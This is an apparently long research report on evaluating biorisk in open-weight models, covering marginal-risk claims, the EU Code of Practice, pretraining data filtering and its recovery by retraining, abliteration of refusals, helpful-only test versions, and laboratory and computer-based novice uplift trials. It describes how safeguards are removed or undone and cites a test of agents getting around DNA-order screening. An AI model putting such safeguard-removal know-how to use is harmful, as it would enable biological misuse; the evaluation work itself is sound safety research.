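The benefit he describes would shrink if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. Thinking Machines similarly proposes releasing models in stages. A company could let users train a model on its servers, where it can monitor them and revoke their access, before deciding whether to publish the weights. This would provide some of the research benefit while the company can still withdraw the model. Thinking Machines has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

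### What a reader needs to check the claim

To check that a release adds no material risk, a reader needs scores for the new model and the existing open models it is compared with on the same tests, with margins of error and the number of refusals on each test.

Readers also need to know how hard the testers tried to get the best performance from a model. Meta tested CWM with six system prompts, and the model's score on the pathogen test ranged from 28.9% to 34.0%. The choice of prompt alone can therefore change a score by more than the difference between two models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai, report about such efforts.

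Finally, the developer must treat its own model and the comparison models the same way, or explain any differences. If Thinking Machines compared a helpful-only Inkling with models that still refused requests, the comparison exaggerated Inkling's relative danger, so the finding that they were comparable is reassuring. If it removed the other models' refusals more successfully than Inkling's, the finding could be wrong. The company does not disclose which models it used for comparison in these tests or whether it altered them. Meta names the models it compared with CWM and lists their settings, but reports trying alternative biology prompts only on CWM. This would tend to raise CWM's scores, which makes Meta's conclusion more convincing.

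### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, would require them to document much of this. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the rules for the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test such models.

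The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. Inkling has 41 billion active parameters, so it would pass the threshold at about 41 trillion tokens. CWM would need about 52 trillion. Thinking Machines does not say in Inkling's card how much text the model was trained on, so outsiders cannot tell whether the presumption applies.

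The Code requires testers to bring out at least as much of a model's capability as the relevant misusers could, and it lists fine-tuning as one method. Testers must have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, and enough engineering support to find refusals that lower the scores. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A developer that relies on safeguards to make a model's risk acceptable must test them against attacks such as fine-tuning, so the developer of an open-weight model can't rely on refusal training that a misuser can easily undo.

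The developer must then send a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. The report must include all relevant test results, the elicitation methods and at least five randomly chosen examples from each evaluation. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have fully brought out the model's abilities, which is close to reporting the safety gap.

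The Code mainly uses an absolute standard. Developers must define measurable capability levels in advance and leave a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. The Code also allows a limited form of marginal reasoning, in which a developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, with benchmark scores no higher apart from minor or negligible differences.

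This is stricter than the comparisons Meta and Thinking Machines made, because being available for download does not make a model a safe reference. The reference must either have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or have passed a full risk assessment. There must also be no other reason to think its risk is unacceptable. To use another company's model, the developer needs its weights and all the other information a full assessment would require.

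Small increases could still accumulate, because the Code lets developers disregard minor gains in capability and does not expressly stop them from using each new model as the reference for the next. If a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the assessment it skipped, but by then nobody could recall an open-weight model.

As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) did not list Meta, Thinking Machines, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai as signatories. OpenAI, Google and Mistral AI had signed. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that do not sign must show by other means that they comply with the AI Act.

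Even a signatory's results may not become public, because the full report goes to the AI Office. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that developers have to publish a summary only when that is necessary to reduce risk, and not for models that count as similarly safe or safer.

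## Deep Ignorance and Evo 2: testing models that were never taught the dangerous material

A developer who can't rely on refusals can try to keep the model from learning dangerous material. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns by predicting text from an enormous collection of documents. Data filtering removes documents on hazardous subjects from that collection before pretraining begins. OpenAI did some of this for gpt-oss.

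Removing a model's refusals reveals little about what knowledge a filter kept out of its training data. gpt-oss did well on questions about creating a biological threat as soon as OpenAI removed its refusals, because it already knew many of the answers. A model that never learned the answers will comply and get them wrong. Its low score accurately reflects its current ability, but anyone with the weights can teach it what the developer left out. Evaluators therefore have to train the model on the missing material themselves and record how much training it needs to gain the ability.

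The result is a cost, in tokens of text, chip-hours or dollars. To judge whether the ability has returned, evaluators need a point of comparison, ideally a twin of the model that someone trained in the same way without the filter. Then

share restored = (score after retraining − filtered score) / (unfiltered score − filtered score)

Training an unfiltered twin costs about as much as training the original, so it is impractical for the largest models. Without a twin, outsiders could measure how quickly retraining improves the hacking ability of Moonshot's filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro, but not how much ability the filter had removed. The best evidence on filtering comes from much smaller models that researchers trained with and without a filter.

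### Language models that never read the biology

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, software flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of biothreat terms. The strict filter deleted every flagged document, which was 8–9% of the collection. In the last stage of training, a milder version used a second program to restore flagged documents that looked harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

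The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP's biology questions, including the 868 that models can't easily guess from the options. They also scored 1,076 questions in a format that never shows the model the answer options together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on these. The filtered models did no worse on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. O'Brien and colleagues caution that deleting so much text may still have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

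They then retrained the models on scientific text about biothreat-related subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with defences added after pretraining. In the unlearning experiments by Che and colleagues, sixteen steps of retraining were enough to recover much of the suppressed knowledge.

The contrast was even clearer with retraining on harmless text, which quickly undid "circuit breaking", a defence that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up, but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. We would expect this if circuit breaking hides knowledge that is still in the model, while filtering prevents the model from acquiring it.

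When the University of Oxford (2025) announced the study, co-author Stephen Casper said that filtering had left the model with "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even if someone tried to train it further. His claim is stronger than the paper's. In the conference version, O'Brien and colleagues write that 300 million tokens is not a very large amount in absolute terms, and that someone able to run 100 steps of retraining could run thousands more at little extra cost. They also acknowledge that better attacks could recover more than theirs did.

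#### Supplying the information in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to the filter largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining combined with text supplied in the prompt.

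This matters because many models now search the web as they work. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is easy to find, a person could look it up without the model, so the model would add little. Their test can't settle this because they designed the questions to be trivial for non-experts who have the abstract. It doesn't show whether a filtered model could explain a paper that a novice would not understand. Such an explanation would help the novice, and a filter might not prevent it.

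An evaluator who tests a filtered model without documents or a search tool will therefore underestimate what it can do in ordinary use.

#### Teaching false information

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding deliberately false biology documents to the training data, hoping to make the filtered models harder to retrain. This gave no convincing benefit, and the false documents often raised the models' scores on the hazardous-knowledge tests. The researchers suspect that the documents familiarised the models with biological language and so helped them exploit shortcuts in the questions.

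If so, the same could happen when someone retrains a filtered model on true documents. Part of any rise in its score might come from better guessing, so the retraining would appear to restore more knowledge than it did.

### Evo 2 and the three tests of BioRiskEval

Evo 2 is an open-weight model that learned to predict DNA sequences much as a language model predicts words. Scientists can use it to generate sequences or estimate the effects of a mutation. Its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants.

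Such models don't answer questions in English, so quizzes like WMDP can't test them. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. The tests measure how well a model predicts viral sequences, ranks mutations by their effect on a virus, and predicts a virus's virulence (how severe a disease it causes). The team ran them on the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2.

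Sequence prediction recovered fastest. After 50 steps of retraining on related viruses, which took 0.72 hours on one H100 chip, Evo 2 predicted the sequences of a species it had not seen about as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training data. This did not extend to more distant relatives. In one case, 1,000 steps reduced the model's uncertainty by about 20% but left it higher than for the harmless sequences. In another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

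Evo 2's scores for mutations initially had an average correlation of 0.034 with laboratory measurements, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Retraining for 28.9 chip-hours, which would cost about $116 at $4 an hour, raised this to 0.164. But Wei and colleagues got almost the same result, 0.159, without retraining, by fitting a simple statistical model to Evo 2's internal activity. For virulence, the same approach gave a correlation of up to 0.46 with the measured values, and retraining added little.

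*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson's plain account of the research, presents this result under a heading that says the dangerous knowledge "was never truly gone". A less alarming explanation is that Evo 2 may have learned general patterns from the genomes that the filter left in, and that these patterns also apply to viruses. Either way, an evaluator who tests only a model's output can miss usable information inside the model.

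#### How much recovery this was

The recovered abilities were weak. A correlation of 0.164 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in how the mutations rank. Wei, Siegel and Henderson consider Evo 2's predictions too modest and unreliable to be easily weaponised. The virulence test has only 369 examples, all from one kind of virus, so nobody knows whether that result applies to others.

There was also no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with, so Wei and colleagues used ESM-2, a family of protein models whose developers had not filtered out viruses. They found that Evo 2's mutation scores came close to ESM-2's. But ESM-2 models are poor at predicting viral mutations compared with other protein models, so this result doesn't mean that Evo 2 regained everything the filter had removed.

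A second team, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), tested how well Evo 2's data filtering holds up under retraining. Retraining improved some of the model's hazardous abilities, but their study also lacked an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data for comparison.

### Protein models with and without viruses

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners trained such twins for *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). They used ESM-2's design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and trained an unfiltered model and several filtered ones at each size. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms, which together made up 4.8% of the data. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11%.

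The models had to fill in hidden parts of a protein sequence, predict the effects of mutations, and provide information about which parts of a folded protein touch. Filtering made the models worse at all three tasks for viral proteins, although it had little clear effect on the smaller models in the last two. Performance on other proteins stayed the same, except on the folding task, where it improved slightly.

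The effect of filtering grew with model size. As the unfiltered models went from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, they became much better at predicting viral mutations. The filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes the safeguard as effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable".

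The word "effective" needs some qualification, because most of the loss in predictive ability came from a single family of viruses. In the largest model, that family accounted for about 77.5% of the total decline in sequence prediction among the families with enough data. It was also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that mutation prediction had worsened. The unfiltered models had performed best on this family, so the filter had more ability to remove.

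#### The price of recovery

Maiwald and colleagues then retrained the filtered models on the proteins that had been left out of their training data. Restoring sequence prediction in the 3-billion-parameter model cost the most, at $47–79 for 12–20 hours of H100 time. Restoring mutation prediction cost less than half as much. Larger models cost more to restore, and the smallest recovered before the first measurement.

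The recovered models also responded to further training like unfiltered ones. After the researchers trained the largest recovered and unfiltered models on laboratory data, their correlation scores on new viral tests differed by at most 0.001. This is better evidence of real recovery than a matching score on one test, because a model that had only learned to do well on that test would probably have scored lower on the new ones.

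In one of these experiments, the result depends heavily on the comparison used. Training on non-viral laboratory data alone raised the filtered model's average correlation on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the initial gap of about 0.116 to the unfiltered model as it was before this training. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, leaving a gap of 0.091. When both models get the same training, the gap therefore shrinks by only about a fifth, and most of the filter's effect remains.

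Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and used a single design, so the exact differences between sizes are uncertain. They also stopped pretraining earlier than ESM-2's original developers did, while the filter's effect was still growing. Their tests measure skill with viral proteins, and no existing benchmark translates that into a risk of harm.

### Filtering and refusal in the Safety Pretraining models

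O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for knowledge but not for propensities, such as willingness to help with harmful requests. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents leaves the model ignorant of the facts, whereas willingness to help doesn't depend on any particular fact.

The Safety Pretraining project built safety measures into the training data of a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its developers published versions of the model with different combinations of these measures. They limited some of the data to text that a classifier had rated safe. They also rewrote unsafe passages as educational or cautionary ones, tagged harmful material, and added conversations in which the model refuses.

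In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) compared six of these versions and four ordinary open models before and after abliteration, a way of removing safeguards without retraining. They gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. They conclude that safeguards based only on refusal are the most fragile. Of the six versions, the one that combined all the measures lost the fewest refusals.

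The design supports the second finding better than the first, because none of the six versions relied on refusal conversations alone. The nearest examples are the ordinary open models, of which Llama 3.3 and GLM-4 lost refusals but Qwen3 lost none. Zhao and Dong eliminated the refusals of three Qwen3 models, so the technique that Agnihotri and colleagues used was probably too weak for Qwen3, and it may have been too weak for the combined version as well.

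O'Brien and colleagues had instead tested how well models from the same project withstood retraining. They found that the filtered versions did not consistently do better than unfiltered ones. Combining measures may therefore protect refusals against one simple intervention but not against a more thorough one. Neither study of these models measured dangerous capability.

### How much retraining is a fair test

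How durable a data filter looks depends on how much the evaluator retrains the model, and researchers have chosen very different amounts. Almost any filter looks durable after very little retraining. Enough retraining will undo any filter, because the evaluator eventually teaches the model the material that its developer withheld.

Medicine is a harmless subject for comparing filters. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models of many sizes. For their largest models, the filter made learning medicine 7,000 times less compute-efficient. This figure measures how much the filter hindered learning during pretraining, and the compute needed to catch up later may differ.

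*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how much retraining a model needs to make up for filtered training data. Medical documents were filtered out of the training data of a model with about 1 billion parameters, which was then retrained on medical papers. After about 100,000 tokens, it predicted new medical papers as well as an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. A second filtered model also received regular updates during pretraining that made it worse at predicting medical text. It needed about 2.1 million tokens to reach the same level, about 20 times as many.

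The table compares these results with the others. Its third column shows retraining as a percentage of the original training, calculated from the published figures.

| Filtered model | Retraining | Share of original training | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 6.9B, biology (O'Brien and colleagues) | 305 million tokens | 0.055% | Withstood it |
| Protein model, 3B, viruses (Maiwald and colleagues) | 0.8–1.3 billion tokens | 0.25–0.4% | Full recovery |
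| Language model, 1B, medicine (Glarou and Jaggi) | 0.1 million tokens | 0.0005% | Matched its twin on medical text |
| The same with suppression added (Glarou and Jaggi) | 2.1 million tokens | 0.01% | Matched its twin on medical text |

Filtering looks about 3,000 times more durable in the first row than in the third. Some of this difference must come from the different subjects, filters and model sizes, but the measure of success probably matters too. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their model could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well theirs predicted the kind of text they were training it on. A model may get better at that prediction by picking up the vocabulary and style of medical papers before it has learned much medicine.

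Two other results support this. Glarou and Jaggi kept retraining the suppressed model well past the point where it matched its twin on medical text, but it still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone. Evo 2 became much better at predicting viral sequences within 100 steps, while its virulence predictions hardly improved. To find out whether a dangerous ability has returned, evaluators should therefore test the ability itself, since text prediction can recover much sooner.

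The first row is also less certain than it looks. O'Brien and colleagues say their models resisted retraining on 300 million tokens, but Maiwald and colleagues say recovering the lost performance takes at most that many. The experiment stopped at 300 million, so it can't show how the models would have responded to more.

#### Computing is cheap

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full retraining run in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues report 17 hours on two chips, which Maiwald and colleagues assume covered all four runs. If each run took 17 hours, it would have cost about $170. The lower figure is more plausible. A run needs about 13 exaFLOPs (13 × 10¹⁸ operations) by the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token, and that costs a little over $40 at the rates Maiwald and colleagues use for their protein models.

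OpenAI imagines an attacker with a seven-figure budget, which is at least 20,000 times the cost of the training run that made filtering look durable. Larger models cost more to retrain, but still far less than that budget. By the same calculation, training a model the size of Inkling, with 41 billion active parameters, on the same 300 million tokens would cost around $250. The actual cost would be higher because a large model needs many chips at once and uses them less efficiently.

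The evidence is mixed on whether larger models need proportionally more retraining. Larger protein models needed retraining equal to a larger share of their original training. But Glarou and Jaggi found that larger models with filtering alone needed slightly fewer retraining tokens, even though their original training had grown about ninefold. Nobody has published a comparison between a filtered model and its unfiltered twin at the size of today's leading open models.

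#### Data and skill may not be

O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker's main obstacle is finding good training material. Based on what WMDP cost to develop, they think collecting suitable text could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Truly hazardous material might be even harder to collect.

If they are right, their own test made the attack easier in one way. They retrained the models on the same documents from which they had drawn the filter's key terms, so the material closely matched what was missing. Few attackers would have such a well-chosen collection, and 300 million well-matched tokens may be far more useful than the same number from whatever an attacker can find.

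The argument is weaker for protein models because most of the relevant sequences are public, but both biological studies suggest that controlling data could help. Evo 2's improvement did not extend to more distant relatives of the viruses in its retraining data. In the protein models, filtering out only some viruses mostly preserved performance on other families, and Maiwald and colleagues conclude that performance on a viral family depends on data from that family. Restricting access to the most dangerous data could therefore make a filter considerably harder to undo.

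Lack of skill is becoming less of an obstacle for attackers. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes language models as a means of removing safeguards from biological models, and treats filters as a way to slow or deter attackers rather than block them. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) examines a more direct route, in which an agent recreates a biological tool from limited published information. AISI expects agents to get better at this. An evaluator's assumption that attackers can't manage a retraining run may stop being true while people are still downloading the model.

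#### Where to stop

Evaluators could reasonably stop retraining a filtered model once the cost exceeds that of the attacker's next-best option. Nobody has reason to spend $10,000 restoring a filtered model's virology knowledge if an equally capable model with that knowledge is free to download. Beyond that point, the filter already provides all the protection it can for now, and evaluators would learn little from further retraining about what misusers are likely to do. This reasoning has the same weakness as any judgement based on marginal risk, since a developer could excuse a weak filter by pointing to other developers who use none.

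It would help if evaluators reported scores at several attacker budgets instead of a single verdict. Readers could then apply their own assumptions about the attacker, and the results would still be useful if computing became cheaper. Most commercial models lack even a detailed public account of how their training data was filtered. When *Deep Ignorance* came out, several leading developers had mentioned filtering hazardous material, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked.

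## From test scores to real-world help: a laboratory trial and an unrestricted GPT-6.2 Astra

Nearly all the scores discussed so far come from models working alone. A person who wants to cause harm has to ask the model useful questions, notice when an answer is wrong and then do the work by hand. A model can outscore virologists on a test and still fail to get a novice through all of that. Uplift is the difference between two success rates:

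uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

A benchmark score does not measure either of these rates. Researchers have to test people in both conditions, and they have seldom done so in a real laboratory.

### 153 novices and eight weeks

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial. Active Site, a non-profit, ran it in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, about half of them from biological subjects, and none had more than two weeks of practice in the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked.

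Participants used harmless materials to work on five tasks that together model reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The laboratory was fully stocked, but participants had to pick what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Nobody taught them any biology. They had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

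The models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added towards the end. All were closed models with their safety classifiers turned off. They were not helpful-only models, because their training could still make them refuse. But the tasks were harmless, so refusals probably hindered few people.

Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with effects ranging from a cut of about three-quarters in novices' success rate to a 2.6-fold increase.

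This design comes close to testing the question behind OpenAI's "High" threshold. Most participants fit the company's definition of a novice, and an internet without chatbots resembles OpenAI's 2021 baseline.

### What the null result rules out

Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to finish. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (from 6.6% to about 12%, at the internet group's rate) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%).

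The trial does count against the large benefit many people expected. By a standard formula, four successes in 77 are consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 13%. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with a record of accurate forecasts, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median prediction was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the group with language models. The virologists' predictions were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

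Some of the secondary results favour the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%). But Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several outcomes, so one significant result among them is only mild evidence.

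They also divided the four tasks after basic pipetting into 22 steps and found that the group with language models was ahead at 21. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent leads would be, because a lead at one step tends to carry over to the next. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task, for example, has also passed the fourth.

Pooling all five tasks, they estimate that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how low the completion rates were. They interpret this as mid-2025 models giving novices a modest benefit at most, which fits the data well.

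In a similar, earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, had employees with no laboratory experience attempt a bacterial experiment, some with an AI reasoning model and some with only the internet. Hong and colleagues note that earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or were short. If 153 people were too few to detect a doubling, a study with ten or fewer can do little more than test the method.

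### Large gains when the work stays on a computer

Models of the same generation helped novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of tasks, some with several language models and some with only the internet. The models again included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

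Overall, language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy with the models was about 3.5 times as high as without them. The table gives some of the scores.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with language models | Experts without AI |
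|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| ABC-Bench, DNA design | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

These are the clearest published gains for novices, but they come from a small number of people. Ten participants without a science background took the written and multiple-choice tests, which make up six of the eight sets. The comparison with experts is also uneven, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

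Long-Form Virology was the exception: the language models made no significant difference when both groups received the published paper describing the underlying method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper let participants read the information they needed instead of searching for it. If so, a good part of the models' help in the other tests came from finding the right information. This result is less certain than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused.

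On many tests the novices did worse than the models alone. In molecular biology, language models working alone scored 49.2%, about twice as much as the novices using them. The novices lost some of the help before any lab work, because they doubted correct answers or didn't know what to ask for. A benchmark score therefore overstates what a novice gets from a model, even when the novice faces the same question.

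Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with language models gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. Their conclusion that the safeguards barely hinder misuse goes too far, because most of the tests consist of proxy questions that models seldom refuse. The figure does suggest that removing the safeguards would have changed these results very little.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands

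The two studies together suggest that laboratory skill is the obstacle. Much the same models helped novices a lot with on-screen tasks but little with laboratory work. Participants' opinions support this too. Both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

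A later review of the transcripts complicates this. One of the core tasks, DNA assembly, starts with choosing materials and a method, which participants could do at a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the language-model group who requested materials chose the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, so the difficulty seemed to be in the hands-on lab work.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks to see what they had used. Many had requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 people had the wrong materials and another four had the wrong method. Only 29 had a chance of succeeding, and 12 of them did, a success rate of 41% rather than the 21% that the original count implies.

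This was also the only task that the group with language models completed less often than the internet group. Hong and colleagues had noticed that the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong reagents.

If all 60 people had started with the right materials and method, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who got the first step right may also have been more careful at the bench. It also covers only one group, and uplift is the difference between two groups. Still, about half of the 60 went wrong at a step where the advice could have prevented the mistake, and 17 more failed despite a sound plan.

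Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Both changes would especially help novices, because novices are the least able to spot an error or phrase a request well.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue more directly against the idea of a skill barrier. They distinguish routine technique, which they think a beginner can learn in days with supervision or weeks without, from expert judgement, which takes years. They think the simplest route to misuse requires only routine technique. They cite the many students who learn laboratory work every year, but students usually have teachers. Active Site's trial supports their argument better, since 55% of the participants without language models mastered cell culture with no instruction. However, few of those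 participants managed all three core tasks in eight weeks, which limits how far the result supports them.

### One GPT-6.2 Astra with several sets of safeguards

Active Site's participants used models that are now more than a year old. The best evidence of what an unrestricted model can do in late 2026 comes from a closed model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of OpenAI's flagship model that share one checkpoint (a saved state of the trained model) but have different safeguards. Some versions had the full safeguards that customers get, and another had its biology classifiers switched off. A version that OpenAI calls "railfree" and never released had neither classifiers nor trained refusals, so it was a helpful-only model.

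All the versions SecureBio plotted scored between about 59% and 62% on the Virology Capabilities Test, excluding refused questions, while experts scored 21.6%. The narrow range fits OpenAI's results for gpt-oss on harmless tests. The new model was at most a small improvement over the earlier GPT-6 Astra, scoring slightly higher on questions about viruses and human pathogens but lower on two other knowledge tests.

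The versions differed sharply on a test of whether an agent can get around the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. The versions with full safeguards refused every request. The railfree version refused none and scored 69.8%, compared with 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra's railfree version. The version with its classifiers off refused 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models with their classifiers off had refused all of them.

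The comparison shows that nearly all of the first GPT-6.2 Astra version's refusals on this test came from the outer filter. Someone who tested only the finished product would have seen 100% refusals and missed how little the model's own training contributed. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30 and had updated versions to test by November 6. With its classifiers off, the updated model refused every request.

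With a railfree version, testers also don't have to decide what counts as a refusal. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April with only the outer filter off, the model partly or completely refused 23% of attempts at a similar screening task, but usually submitted a partly correct answer anyway. Scoring those attempts as zero or leaving them out hides the help they contained.

An evaluator who removes the safety training from an open-weight model has no matching version from the developer for comparison. If the modified model scores low, it may lack the knowledge, the removal may have damaged it, or it may still refuse some questions. With GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio could compare the railfree scores with those of the other versions and largely rule out damage and remaining refusals on tests that no version refused.

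OpenAI's version may not be a perfect control either. If OpenAI made it by further training, that training could have had side effects like those Khursheed and colleagues found in other helpful-only models. SecureBio also has to trust OpenAI's description of the model it received, whereas anyone can inspect an open model's files. The larger difference is that OpenAI, which fixed the weak refusals before release, could also have fixed them afterwards, while the developer of an open-weight model could not.

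Even this careful comparison involves no human user. The screening test measures designs on a computer, so a high score does not show that anyone could use them. When GPT-5.6 Sol's railfree version set a record on such a test in June, SecureBio said the method the model had found would be inconvenient for a malicious person to carry out.

### Which way the tests are wrong

The tests overstated the danger of mid-2025 models. o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, but access to o3 and its rivals did not detectably increase the number of novices who completed the core laboratory tasks. Scoring above the expert baseline was therefore not enough for real uplift. GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% is 17 points higher than o3's score, but this is weak evidence of greater uplift because the test had already failed to predict the laboratory result.

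The null result is much weaker evidence about today's models. The transcripts show that many of the failures came from specific errors, which newer models no longer make. Newer models also do more of the work themselves. The railfree GPT-6.2 Astra could rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, reaching 78% to 107% of the original tools' performance. A novice who gives an agent a whole computing task no longer has to ask for each step correctly, but the agent still can't do the physical lab work.

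Much of this gain also applies to open-weight models. Judging by its score on the revised virology test, GLM-5.2 is probably at least as strong at virology as the models in the trial. No published laboratory trial appears to have used an open-weight model with its refusals removed.

The trial's conditions could bias its result in either direction. A determined misuser can spend more than 156 hours, study at home and get help from other people, none of which Active Site allowed. Participants also had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those who had the models never uploaded a picture of their work. But Active Site provided the laboratory, the materials and a clear definition of success, and it let people do the tasks separately. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

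Hands-on skill probably limits what a novice can do with any model, but it probably explains less of the 2025 failure than the headline result suggests. Better advice should raise the number who finish, though we can only guess by how much. When Parry and colleagues told their forecasters the result and asked about a repeat with 2026 models, the median prediction for the group with language models was only 7%, rising to 11% by 2030. They made these predictions before the reanalysis of the transcripts came out.

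The forecasters also estimated how uplift would affect actual harm. The median forecaster first gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, and lowered it to 0.2% after seeing the trial. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without, the median would be 0.7%. On this view, a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would raise the risk to roughly double the first estimate, because a successful attack depends on much besides laboratory work.

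### Trials for models that nobody can recall

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, proposes in a post for METR (2026) that researchers run such trials about twice a year and rely on quicker benchmarks in between. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, so testing each one this way is impractical. He adds that the plan only works for releases that a company can reverse to some degree.

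For an open-weight model, the trial would have to take place before the weights are published. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after putting the model online, while Active Site's trial took eight weeks, not counting preparation. Money is a smaller obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million that Righetti gives as the cost of LAB-Bench, a set of biology benchmarks.

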